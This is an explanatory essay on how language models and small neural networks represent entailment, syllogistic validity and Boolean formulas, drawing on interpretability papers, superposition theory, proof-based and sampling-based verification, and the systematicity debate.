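A language model trained on text alone can learn entailment only if the text carries information about it. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that text carries this information if speakers follow philosopher Paul Grice's principles, trying to be truthful and informative without wasting words. Such speakers would rarely add "I have a cat" after "I have two cats", because the listener already knows that.

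According to the theorem, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. The sign $ marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability that a text consists of x alone. The left side measures how often speakers go on to y after x, relative to stopping. The right side does the same for saying y twice, which is always redundant. With invented counts per million texts, the test works like this:

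| | "I have two cats" (x), "I have a cat" (y) | "I have two cats" (x), "I have a dog" (y) |
|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 5 | 100 |
| x alone | 500 | 500 |
| Left side | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| y, then y | 10 | 10 |
| y alone | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Right side | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entailment? | yes | no |

The proof assumes that a speaker with beliefs w, having said x, says y with probability

p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I(y | x; w) − c(y))

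where I is the information the listener gains, c is the cost of saying the sentence, and α sets how much the speaker cares about being informative. If x entails y, then I is zero, and only the cost of y makes it less likely than stopping. The same is true when a speaker repeats y, so the two sides are equal.

The converse is less secure. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later correction to the theorem, that the two sides can also match when y nearly contradicts x. Suppose y is false in 99 of 100 situations that fit x, so speakers never say it in those 99. In the remaining situation, y is so informative that speakers say it 100 times as often as a redundant sentence of the same cost. On average, y then follows x exactly as often as the redundant sentence would.

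The theorem also concerns the true probabilities, which are unknown. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing four-word sentences by counting would require a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 was trained on. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, because each extra word multiplies the amount by about 21. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but training does little to improve its estimate of p(yy), the probability of a sentence followed by itself, since people rarely say the same thing twice in a row. The researchers tried the test only on an artificial language with three possible situations and seven utterances. With a simulated Gricean speaker, simple models gave more nearly equal ratios for entailed pairs.

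They also proved a more general result that doesn't assume Gricean speakers. If every difference in meaning affects the probabilities of texts, then some relation between those probabilities matches entailment. The proof doesn't identify the relation or guarantee that a computer could calculate it.

Merrill and colleagues then tried the test on real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. Their score was the logarithm of the left side minus the logarithm of the right side. In the table, the entailed pair scores 0 and the other pair about 3. On four standard datasets of sentence pairs, the score separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, but entailed pairs tended to score higher, not lower as expected. Treating a higher score as a sign of entailment worked better in models that were better at predicting text.

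To find out why, they looked for redundancy in real text. The preceding five sentences entailed 0.24% of the sentences they sampled from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those from news articles. Under their assumptions, Gricean speakers would produce such sentences at most about 0.005% of the time. About 44% of the entailed sentences were repetitions and 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as a reviewer saying some oysters were disappointing after listing their faults.

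Allowing for speakers who repeat themselves in case the listener missed something didn't correct the direction of the test. Allowing for explanations might correct it, because a conclusion is easier to take in after the reasons for it. But that wouldn't explain why the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". Word overlap may also cause part of the reversed signal, since language models tend to assign higher probability to words that have just appeared, and entailed sentences often reuse words from the sentences that entail them.

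Text statistics therefore contain information about entailment, but a score whose direction depends on the type of sentence isn't a usable test for it. The experiments only cover models up to 2023, so their results can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The theorem is about text rather than any particular model, so newer models don't make it outdated.

### "Every dog is an animal"

Entailments between category words might appear in the geometry of activations instead. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) draws on an account by Park and colleagues (2024), in which broad and narrow concepts occupy perpendicular parts of the space. For example, the direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals is perpendicular to the one that distinguishes animals from other things. Alternatives at the same level form the corners of a shape, such as a triangle for dog, cat and horse, and their directions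 may overlap.

For an invented example, let the direction for "animal" be (1, 0, 0), the one for "dog" (0, 1, 0) and the one for "cat" (0, 0.8, 0.6). If both kinds of animal have three units of "animal" and one unit of their own direction, the activations are

dog: (3, 1, 0)
cat: (3, 0.8, 0.6)

A probe along the "animal" direction gives 3 for both the dog and the cat. Changing the dog into a cat moves the activation but leaves this value the same, as we would want from a representation of "every dog is an animal".

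Right angles alone are weak evidence for such a representation. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are typically within about one degree of perpendicular, so the directions for unrelated concepts would probably be nearly perpendicular too. Perpendicularity is also symmetric, so it can't show which concept includes the other. Better evidence would be finding the "animal" component whenever "dog" is present, but often finding "animal" without "dog".

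Sparse autoencoders have trouble with this arrangement. *From Flat to Hierarchical* built artificial activations from a tree of concepts, controlled how much alternatives at the same level overlapped, and compared the directions that autoencoders learned with the true ones. Existing autoencoders, including one designed for hierarchies, didn't recover the structure faithfully.

One reason is that they compute all component strengths in a single step. Suppose an autoencoder reads the dog activation along the three directions above. It gets 3 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "cat", although there is no cat, and rebuilds the activation as (3, 1.64, 0.48). Training can produce better reading directions, but doing so gets harder as more overlapping concepts share the space.

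The paper's alternative picks one component at a time and subtracts it. Subtracting "animal" first leaves (0, 1, 0), and subtracting "dog" next leaves nothing. This design came closest to the true structure of the artificial tree. The larger tests used networks for images and captions, so they don't show how language models represent animals.

The sparsity penalty also causes a problem called feature absorption. Describing the dog activation with separate "animal" and "dog" components gives a penalty of 3 + 1 = 4, while a single component pointing along (3, 1, 0) gives a penalty of only √10, or about 3.2. Because every dog is an animal, an autoencoder can reduce the penalty by including the "animal" direction in its "dog" component. The separate "animal" component may then respond to cats and horses but not to dogs, and someone inspecting it would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't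 represent dogs as animals.

### Validity against plausibility

People tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reported a similar bias in the language models of the time. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues mention this bias as a weakness that people and models share, so it alone doesn't distinguish networks from human minds.

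Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the source of the bias in activations. They studied ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,280 syllogisms like the one about canines. The syllogisms covered all 64 possible pairs of premises, with ten sets of nouns such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half had true conclusions and half had false ones. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the larger models, gave these shares of correct answers:

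| Argument | Conclusion | Answering directly | Reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | true | 100% | 98.7% |
| Valid | false | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | true | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid | false | 98.0% | 100% |

The content effect is the average advantage when plausibility agrees with validity. For direct answers it is

[(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] / 2 = 34.8 points

and with written reasoning it falls to about 9.5. Across the ten models it ranged from 6.3 to 41.8 points for direct answers and from −0.6 to 14.7 with written reasoning.

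The researchers computed a validity vector as the difference between the model's mean activations on arguments it classified as valid and on those it classified as invalid, taken just before the answer. They computed a plausibility vector in the same way from single statements that the model classified as true or false. Adding or subtracting either vector in late layers flipped nearly all the answers on the corresponding task.

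In the two models reported in most detail, the cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility vectors was about 0.5 to 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The validity vector's similarity to vectors for two unrelated yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a request is harmful, was between −0.17 and 0.13. In nine of the ten models, the plausibility vector could flip most validity judgments in at least one layer, and the validity vector could flip most plausibility judgments.

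These vectors represent the model's verdicts, which may be wrong. A model that judged validity purely by plausibility would also have a validity vector. Verdicts may also be easier to decode than the logical property itself. In the study of impossible statements in Gemma 3, Lee found that a probe for the model's own verdict reached a balanced accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.79 for the correct label. The 0.92 figure is uncertain because the model called only 12 of the 85 statements coherent.

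The late layers also help determine the next word, and "valid" is closer in meaning to "true" than to "harmless". Some of the similarity between the vectors may therefore come from the answer words. One could test this by having the model answer with arbitrary labels, with A meaning "valid" in half of the prompts and "invalid" in the other half.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found that, across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity of the vectors went with a content effect 5.6 points larger. Yet written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect without significantly changing the similarity, so the overlap between the vectors can't explain why written reasoning helps. Perhaps it leads the model to a better verdict without changing how the model represents verdicts.

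They also tried to remove the bias. They averaged the activations for all validity questions, subtracted the average for all plausibility questions, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer's activations while the model judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on whether the conclusion was plausible. The difference vector also contains everything else that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, such as their wording, so its success doesn't show that it isolates validity.

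The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than the strongest current ones. Several still got over 97% of the syllogisms right when they could reason in writing. The results are most relevant to answers models give without written reasoning.

### Statistical cues in logic puzzles

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that models confuse validity with plausibility because most valid arguments in the models' training text also have true premises. More varied text might weaken that association. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang et al., 2022) describes cues that come from logic itself and are much harder to avoid.

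In "On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data", Zhang et al. (2022) trained BERT to decide whether a statement follows from a list of facts and if-then rules. It did extremely well on new puzzles generated in the same way as its training puzzles. It failed on puzzles generated in a different way, although the logic was the same. A network that had learned the rules of inference should have solved both.

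One cue was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements in puzzles with more rules are more often provable. For example, suppose that A is true, the question is whether C follows, and the possible rules are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "if A then C". There are eight possible puzzles:

| Number of rules | Number of puzzles | Puzzles in which C follows |
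|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Answering "yes" whenever there are at least two rules gets seven of the eight right without reading the rules. In one of the datasets Zhang and colleagues used, the answer was "yes" for well over half of the puzzles with more than 40 rules.

The researchers removed this cue for puzzles with up to 80 rules by balancing the answers for each number of rules. But they argue that such cues occur in any dataset not specifically designed to prevent them, because the effect of adding rules doesn't depend on how the puzzles are sampled. Removing one cue also leaves others. In the small example, we could keep two copies of the puzzle with only "if A then C" and one copy of each other one-rule puzzle. The number of rules is then useless as a cue, but checking whether some rule ends in C still gives the right answer in three cases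 out of four. Removing 20 yes-or-no cues together would mean balancing the answers within about a million combinations.

BERT is an old model, so its failure is little evidence of what current models can do, but the argument about datasets still applies, including to the syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues. No conclusion follows from two premises that both contain "no" or "not", or from two that both begin with "some". These patterns cover 28 of the 64 premise pairs, and 27 of the remaining 36 have a valid conclusion. The invalid arguments in the dataset all use premise pairs from which nothing follows. Checking only for these words therefore classifies 55 of the 64 pairs correctly, or 86%, without looking at the conclusion or the order of the nouns. Qwen2.5-32B did worse when answering directly. A probe that predicted validity on this dataset with 86% accuracy might likewise be detecting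 only the words "no", "not" and "some".

### Detecting reasoning or its format

Probes for kinds of reasoning have a more extreme version of this problem. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three datasets, one meant to test deduction (applying rules), one induction (generalising from examples) and one abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind came from a single dataset with its own style, so the probe could have been identifying the dataset instead.

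To test this, they predicted each activation from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. The probe's accuracy fell to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. They concluded that it had detected only format.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because each of the three kinds of reasoning comes from a different dataset. Subtracting the part of the activations that the dataset predicts gives the three groups almost the same average activation, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to separate them by. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model had a separate mechanism for each kind of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove real information along with format. Neither the original 100% accuracy nor the fall to 33.5% is therefore evidence about whether the model represents kinds of reasoning.

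Their intervention can't settle the question either. They chose questions the model had answered wrongly and pushed its activations from one kind of reasoning towards another. This corrected 40.0% of the answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but the test used at most 15 questions. A useful comparison would need deductive and inductive questions with the same format, topics and vocabulary.

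Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested components that seem to respond to reasoning. In 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they picked the 100 components most strongly associated with written-out reasoning rather than ordinary web text. Then they took a few of the words or phrases that each component responds to most and inserted them into web text that contained no reasoning.

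Between 45% and 90% of the components became more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects; in the three main models, 23% to 66% of the components showed a large effect. Many supposed reasoning components thus respond to words that are common in reasoning, such as "wait" or "let", wherever those words occur.

For 248 of the components that passed this test, another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote text that contained no reasoning but was meant to activate them. It also paraphrased passages of reasoning, trying to keep the meaning without activating the components. It found counterexamples for every component, and none qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is strict, since the model had up to ten rounds to find failures. It would help to know how often a component with an undisputed meaning, such as one for France, fails this second test.

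Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour such words. Suppose an activation has one part of length 1 along a single direction, for the word "wait", and another part of length 1 for the reasoning itself, spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 0.1. If an autoencoder already has all the right directions, minimising the usual loss with a weight of 0.4 on the sparsity penalty reduces every strength by half that weight, 0.2, and sets those below 0.2 to zero. "Wait" keeps a strength of 0.8 and all 100 reasoning directions disappear, although the two parts were equally large. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a property with one consistent marker over one that takes many forms.

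The same calculation limits what the experiment can show. Testing components one at a time will miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, and Ma and colleagues say their results don't rule out such reasoning. The edits to GPT-OSS make it plausible, since moving a word to a new role worked well only when the researchers changed many tokens together.

A reliable detector of reasoning still wouldn't be a detector of validity, because people also write out invalid arguments step by step. Testing for validity requires pairs that differ in little else:

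- All wugs are blicks. All blicks are daxes. Therefore, all wugs are daxes.
- All wugs are blicks. All daxes are blicks. Therefore, all wugs are daxes.

The first argument is valid and the second is not, although they have the same words, conclusion and format. A probe could still succeed by memorising the word order of a few argument forms, so the test should also include forms that the researcher withheld from the probe's training data.

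## Boolean formulas in the weights, and claims about every input

Activations come from running a network on a sample of inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so in principle they determine what the network does on all of them, including untested ones. In some small networks that learned logical formulas, researchers have recovered the formulas from the weights alone.

### A neuron as a logic gate

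A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. In the simplest kind, the output is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If the inputs x and y both have a weight of 1, the bias decides which logical function the neuron computes:

| x, y | Total with bias −1.5 | Output | Total with bias −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
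| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

With weights of 1 on x and y, a bias of −1.5 gives "and", and a bias of −0.5 gives "or". A negative weight negates its input, so x − y − 0.5 is above zero only for "x and not y". ReLU neurons work similarly. ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "and", and ReLU(x + y) is above zero exactly when "x or y" is true.

Training produces the same difference. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on formulas built from "and" and on a formula that used only "or". The neurons that push the output towards "true" had an average bias of −0.61 for "and" and 0.008 for "or".

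### When a network encodes a set of formulas

Calling a neuron an "and" gate assumes that its inputs and output stand for the truth of particular statements. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, build this assumption into a definition of when a network N encodes a set of formulas L. The definition needs three things:

- an encoding map, which links each state of the network to a set of possible worlds, where a world makes every basic statement either true or false
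- the states that count, which are the ones the network settles into or, if it only passes information forwards, its pairs of input and output
- a rule for combining the worlds from all these states into one set, M(N)

If M(L) is the set of worlds in which every formula in L is true, the network is a "neural model" of L when

M(N) is not empty and M(N) ⊆ M(L)

and it encodes L when, in the usual simplified version, M(N) = M(L).

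One of their examples has three formulas: "A", "if A then C" and "if B then C". The network has a neuron for each letter and a hidden neuron h. Neuron A always outputs 1, B always outputs 0, h computes "A or B", and C copies h.

| Update | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and later | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network settles into a single world, in which A and C are true and B is false. In ordinary logic the formulas also allow a world in which B is true, so the network is a neural model of them but doesn't encode them. In logic programming a statement counts as false unless some rule makes it true. By that standard the formulas allow only the world the network settles into, so the network does encode them.

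The example relies on a natural encoding map, with one neuron per statement. If any map is allowed, the definition becomes trivial. Someone could link the network's one settled state to the worlds in which "if it rains, the streets are wet" is true, and the network would then encode a formula about rain. Flexible maps cause the same problem in causal abstraction. d'Avila Garcez and Odense know of no general conditions that separate good maps from bad ones, so a researcher should at least fix the map before testing formulas.

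The definition also allows no exceptions. A network does not satisfy the formula "for every image, if it shows a cat, it still shows a cat after the cat has moved to the left" if it fails on even one image.

### Reading clauses from the signs of weights

Adler and colleagues call their approach combinatorial interpretability, because it looks mainly at whether weights are positive or negative and much less at their exact values. One of their networks had 16 yes-or-no inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It had to learn a formula that joins eight pairs of variables:

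(x₃ and x₁₁) or (x₉ and x₁₃) or … or (x₁ and x₁₄)

Each variable occurs in exactly one pair. The training data were 30,000 random inputs, each with two to six true variables, and about half of the inputs satisfied the formula.

The 16 weights leading from one input to the hidden neurons form a column of the weight matrix. The matrix looked unstructured until the researchers put the columns for paired variables side by side and kept only the rows for neurons that push the output towards "true". In these rows, the two columns of each pair were almost identical. For example, x₃ and x₁₁ both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Adler and colleagues call such a set of neurons a code.

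As a simplified example, suppose every weight inside a code is 1, every other weight is 0 and every bias is −1. If x₃ and x₁₁ are true, each of their six neurons outputs ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, for a total of 6. The code for x₄ shares only neurons 0 and 4 with the code for x₃, so if x₃ and x₄ are true, the total is 2. The output neuron can separate these two cases by their totals, but neuron 4 alone can't, because it belongs to the codes of four different pairs.

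The remaining neurons push the output towards "false". They respond when one member of a pair is true without the other, which is close to XOR. On neuron 3, for instance, x₃ and x₄ both have positive weights, so together they push the output strongly towards "false", while the weights of x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs and largely cancel.

The researchers used this structure to recover the formula. For each column, they ignored the signs, found the column it correlated with most, and guessed that the two columns' variables form a pair. They tested this on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. When a network had enough data to do well on new inputs, the procedure almost always recovered the whole formula. The method is still statistical, but it correlates weights, so it doesn't depend on a choice of inputs. However, it requires knowing in advance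 that the formula consists of pairs.

The recovered formula is the one the network was trained to compute, but this doesn't prove that the network computes it on every input. The training inputs never had more than six true variables. An input with eight true variables, one from each pair, makes the formula false, but it activates parts of every code at once. With 16 variables, one can check all 65,536 inputs, but with 100 variables that is impossible.

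The weights can also reveal which of several equivalent formulas a network uses. Adler and colleagues trained a network on pairs joined the other way round, (x₃ or x₁₁) and (x₉ or x₁₂) and so on. They expected "or" in the hidden layer and "and" at the output. Instead, hidden neurons detected pairs in which both variables were false, and any such pair pushed the output towards "false". The network had learned

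not [(not x₃ and not x₁₁) or (not x₉ and not x₁₂) or …]

which is the same function by De Morgan's laws. The definition of encoding can't tell the two formulas apart, because they are true in the same worlds.

### Where the codes stop working

In a further series of experiments, each clause joined four of 32 variables with "and", and the networks had 16, 32 or 64 hidden neurons. Errors started to build up when there were about as many clauses as neurons. Adler and colleagues explain this by counting positive weights. With j neurons and ℓ inputs there are jℓ weights. About half of the neurons push towards "true", and about half of their weights are positive, which leaves jℓ/4. A clause needs four of these on every neuron in its code, so with k clauses the average code contains about

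jℓ / (16k)

neurons. For 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, this gives 2, which is almost exactly what they measured. In all three sizes of network, errors appeared when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2.

The formula implies that errors start at one clause per neuron only because these networks had 32 inputs. With 64 inputs, codes of the same length would allow twice as many clauses. The formula also isn't a strict limit, because it ignores weights that several clauses share. At 64 clauses it allows j/32 neurons per clause. Random signs would give each clause that many, because half the neurons push towards "true" and four random signs are all positive one time in 16. The argument is therefore better evidence about the codes that training finds than about the best possible codes.

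The codes also give an incomplete account of the computation. A larger network had to detect four consecutive ones in a string of 128 bits. Adler and colleagues extracted a code for each position and used only these codes to read the hidden layer. The network wrongly detected a match in 0.71% of strings without one and missed 1.65% of real matches, compared with 6.82% and 7.66% for the codes. However, the codes gave the exact locations of the matches for 82.6% of strings, although the network never had to output locations.

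These networks have a single hidden layer. Some receive each variable as a separate input, but in most of the experiments with four-variable clauses, a known first layer mixed the variables before they reached the hidden neurons. Adler and colleagues undid this mixing by multiplying the weights by the first layer's matrix. In a language model, every layer receives a mixture of many concepts. Undoing the mixing in later layers would require working out what each earlier layer computes, which Adler and colleagues present as an open problem.

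### More gates than neurons

The codes in these experiments overlap even though there were enough neurons to give each pair its own neuron. Overlap becomes necessary when a network has to compute more functions than it has neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme case, a layer that computes "and" for every pair of m inputs, which is 499,500 pairs when m is 1,000.

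In their construction, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs with a weight of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of its inputs are true. To read off "a and b", one averages all the neurons that receive both a and b. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and two of them also receive c:

| True inputs | Outputs of the 20 neurons | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
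| a and b | 20 ones | 1 | 1 |
| a and c | 2 ones, 18 zeros | 0.1 | 0 |
| a, b and c | 2 twos, 18 ones | 1.1 | 1 |

The error stays small as long as few inputs are true at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed limit on the number of true inputs, about log⁸m / ε² neurons are enough to keep every error below ε. This grows far more slowly than the number of pairs, but the bound is smaller only when m is very large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, calculates that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constant factors, the bound is then 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion needed for one neuron per pair.

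Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved an upper limit. For a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n functions, because the weights must hold enough bits to specify which functions to compute. For example, a network that rearranges 1,000 inputs into a particular order must specify one of 1,000! possible orders, which takes at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires at least 1,067 weights, roughly the number in one layer that connects 33 neurons to 33 others. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit and make no errors, provided that only a few inputs are true at once.

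The two results are compatible, even though Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons than this limit seems to allow. Their layer computes every pair, so it doesn't have to store a choice of pairs. That choice lies in the read-off, which is not part of the layer. Adler and Shavit, by contrast, require the network to produce a particular list of functions, with its inputs and outputs compressed as well.

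Gates that share neurons can also fail together, which concentrates many errors on a few inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that bringing the average number of wrong outputs close to zero can take more neurons than making all outputs correct on almost every input. For instance, if one input in a million causes two million wrong outputs, the average is two errors per input, even if the other 99.9999% of inputs cause none.

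Hänni and colleagues' most important theorem for interpretability is that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already allows a weighted sum to read "and" for every pair, with small error. This makes XOR readable too, which they suggest could explain the unexpected XORs in language models. In a small network for the same task, *Compressed Computation* (2025) found that freezing the first layer at random values still produced a similar pattern of read-off weights, and that the cleaner weights from training reduced the error only by a constant factor. A probe that detects "and" in a trained network is therefore no evidence that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

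### What sampling cannot exclude

Suppose a network passes n tests on independent random inputs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e⁻ᵖⁿ for small p. Rates for which this chance is below 5% can be ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, and after a million it could be as high as three in a million. For a function of 100 yes-or-no variables, the lower rate would allow about 4 × 10²⁴ failures among the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs. The bound also applies only to inputs that resemble the tests, so it doesn't apply when someone searches for failures on purpose.

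We can answer such a question directly from the weights. Suppose training left the "and" neuron, which has a bias of −1.5, with small weights on 100 irrelevant inputs. Without these weights, its total is always at least 0.5 away from zero. If one pass through the weights shows that each of the 100 is at most 0.004 in size, together they can shift the total by at most 0.4, so the neuron computes "and" correctly on all 2¹⁰² inputs.

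Now suppose the stray weights are 0.02 in size, half of them positive and half negative. If x is true, y is false, every stray input with a positive weight is on and every one with a negative weight is off, the total is 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1. Among random inputs with x true and y false, only about one in 11 million causes this error. A million random tests would probably miss it, but someone who reads the weights can immediately construct an input that causes it.

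### How an explanation shortens a proof

The simplest way to prove a claim about a whole network is to run every input, but this quickly becomes impossible as the number of inputs grows. A network that adds two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. Knowing how the network works can reduce the number of cases. Suppose its weights show that it adds one bit at a time, as in written addition. Each step takes two bits and a carry, so it has eight cases, and the 64 steps have 512 in total. A proof then needs to check these 512 cases and confirm that each step passes its carry to the next.

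In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Their main obstacle was leftover error of the kind the stray weights illustrate. A short proof has to assume the worst case, in which all these errors add up, although on most inputs they largely cancel. The worst cases multiply over several layers, so the guarantee can become too weak to be useful even if the explanation is essentially right.

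The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, aims for something weaker than proof. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's goal, which is to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation. One intended use is estimating how often an AI system would do something catastrophic when such cases are too rare to turn up in a sample.

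In ARC's example, an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so observing a single case would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about a million samples and multiply the results. This estimate is accurate only if the conditions really are independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher.

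ARC conjectures that such estimates are possible for every network, and calls this the "matching sampling principle". Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. Under this principle, an estimator given a suitable explanation of the network can match that error in about the same time without sampling. The explanation may be as long as the network's list of weights, and no human needs to understand it. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

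The principle isn't fully formal, because ARC has no exact definition of an estimate that follows from structure. ARC illustrates the idea with a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs, although the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, but ARC's estimator would count only the 100 known cases and return 100/2ⁿ for a network with n input bits, until it receives an explanation that covers the other inputs.

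In 2025, ARC found methods that match sampling for several random problems, such as estimating how many assignments of truth values satisfy a random formula made of "or" clauses joined by "and". For multilayer networks with random weights, it had a sketch of a proof and a method that worked in experiments. For trained networks, it had only partial results, on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training changes only the output weights. These networks are much simpler than a language model, and random weights lack the learned structure that is supposed to give ARC's approach its advantage.

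Even a perfect estimate of an average wouldn't establish a claim about every input. A network that takes 100 yes-or-no values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁸ still means it fails on about a trillion of them. That rate may be low enough for safety, but a single exception makes a rule of inference invalid.

### Formulas that transformers can express

Another kind of theorem covers all possible weights and describes which functions an architecture can compute. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list transformers as equivalent to first-order logic with majority. In this logic, sentences about the positions in a text can begin "for every position", "for some position" or "for most positions". "Most of the words are 'yes'" needs "for most positions", because first-order logic without it cannot express a majority in texts of every length.

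In the result they cite, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) prove that for any transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, some sentence of this logic describes its yes-or-no answers. This isn't an equivalence, because the proof doesn't show that every such sentence has a transformer that computes it. The result also covers only answers that the transformer gives directly, without writing out intermediate steps.

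If such a theorem shows that no choice of weights computes a function, training can't find one, but a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. For example, when the formulas with four-variable clauses have as many clauses as the network has hidden neurons, giving each clause its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), would solve the task perfectly. The networks Adler and colleagues trained instead used overlapping codes and began to make errors at about that number of clauses.

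The result can also depend on how training measures errors. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained networks with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, of which about two were active at a time. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well, although its outputs were somewhat too small. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs, much like the codes for Boolean formulas.

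The error measure affects which solution training favours. A single error of size 1 and a hundred errors of size 0.1 have the same sum of squares, 1. The sum of fourth powers is 1 for the single error but only 0.01 for the hundred small ones, so training with fourth powers favours spreading the error. The architecture was the same in both cases, so a theorem about what it can express would not have been enough to predict which solution training would find.

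BERT shows the same gap on a logical inference task. Zhang and colleagues used puzzles made of facts and if-then rules, and chose them so that some setting of BERT's weights would solve every one exactly, but training did not find such a setting.

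## What the results mean for theories of neural computation

The best-known argument against neural networks as theories of the mind depends on a gap between what a network can do and what it has to do, like the one in BERT's case.

### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), compared two kinds of theory. Classical theories treat thinking as the manipulation of symbols, as in a computer program. Connectionist theories treat it as activity in a neural network. In both, mental states represent things, but only classical theories give those states parts, in the way that sentences have words. The argument has five steps:

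1. Thoughts come in families. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann".
2. This is not a coincidence. Nobody understands one of these sentences and is baffled by the other, and a theory of the mind has to explain why.
3. Classical theories explain it. They represent the sentence as I(a, b, c), which contains one symbol for introducing and one for each person. A mind that has these symbols and the rule for combining them can also form I(b, c, a).
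4. Connectionist theories don't explain it. A network could have a state for one of the two thoughts and none for the other, and nothing in the idea of a network rules this out.
5. Someone could wire a network so that its states work exactly like I(a, b, c). But then the symbols explain the systematicity, and the network is only the machinery that runs them.

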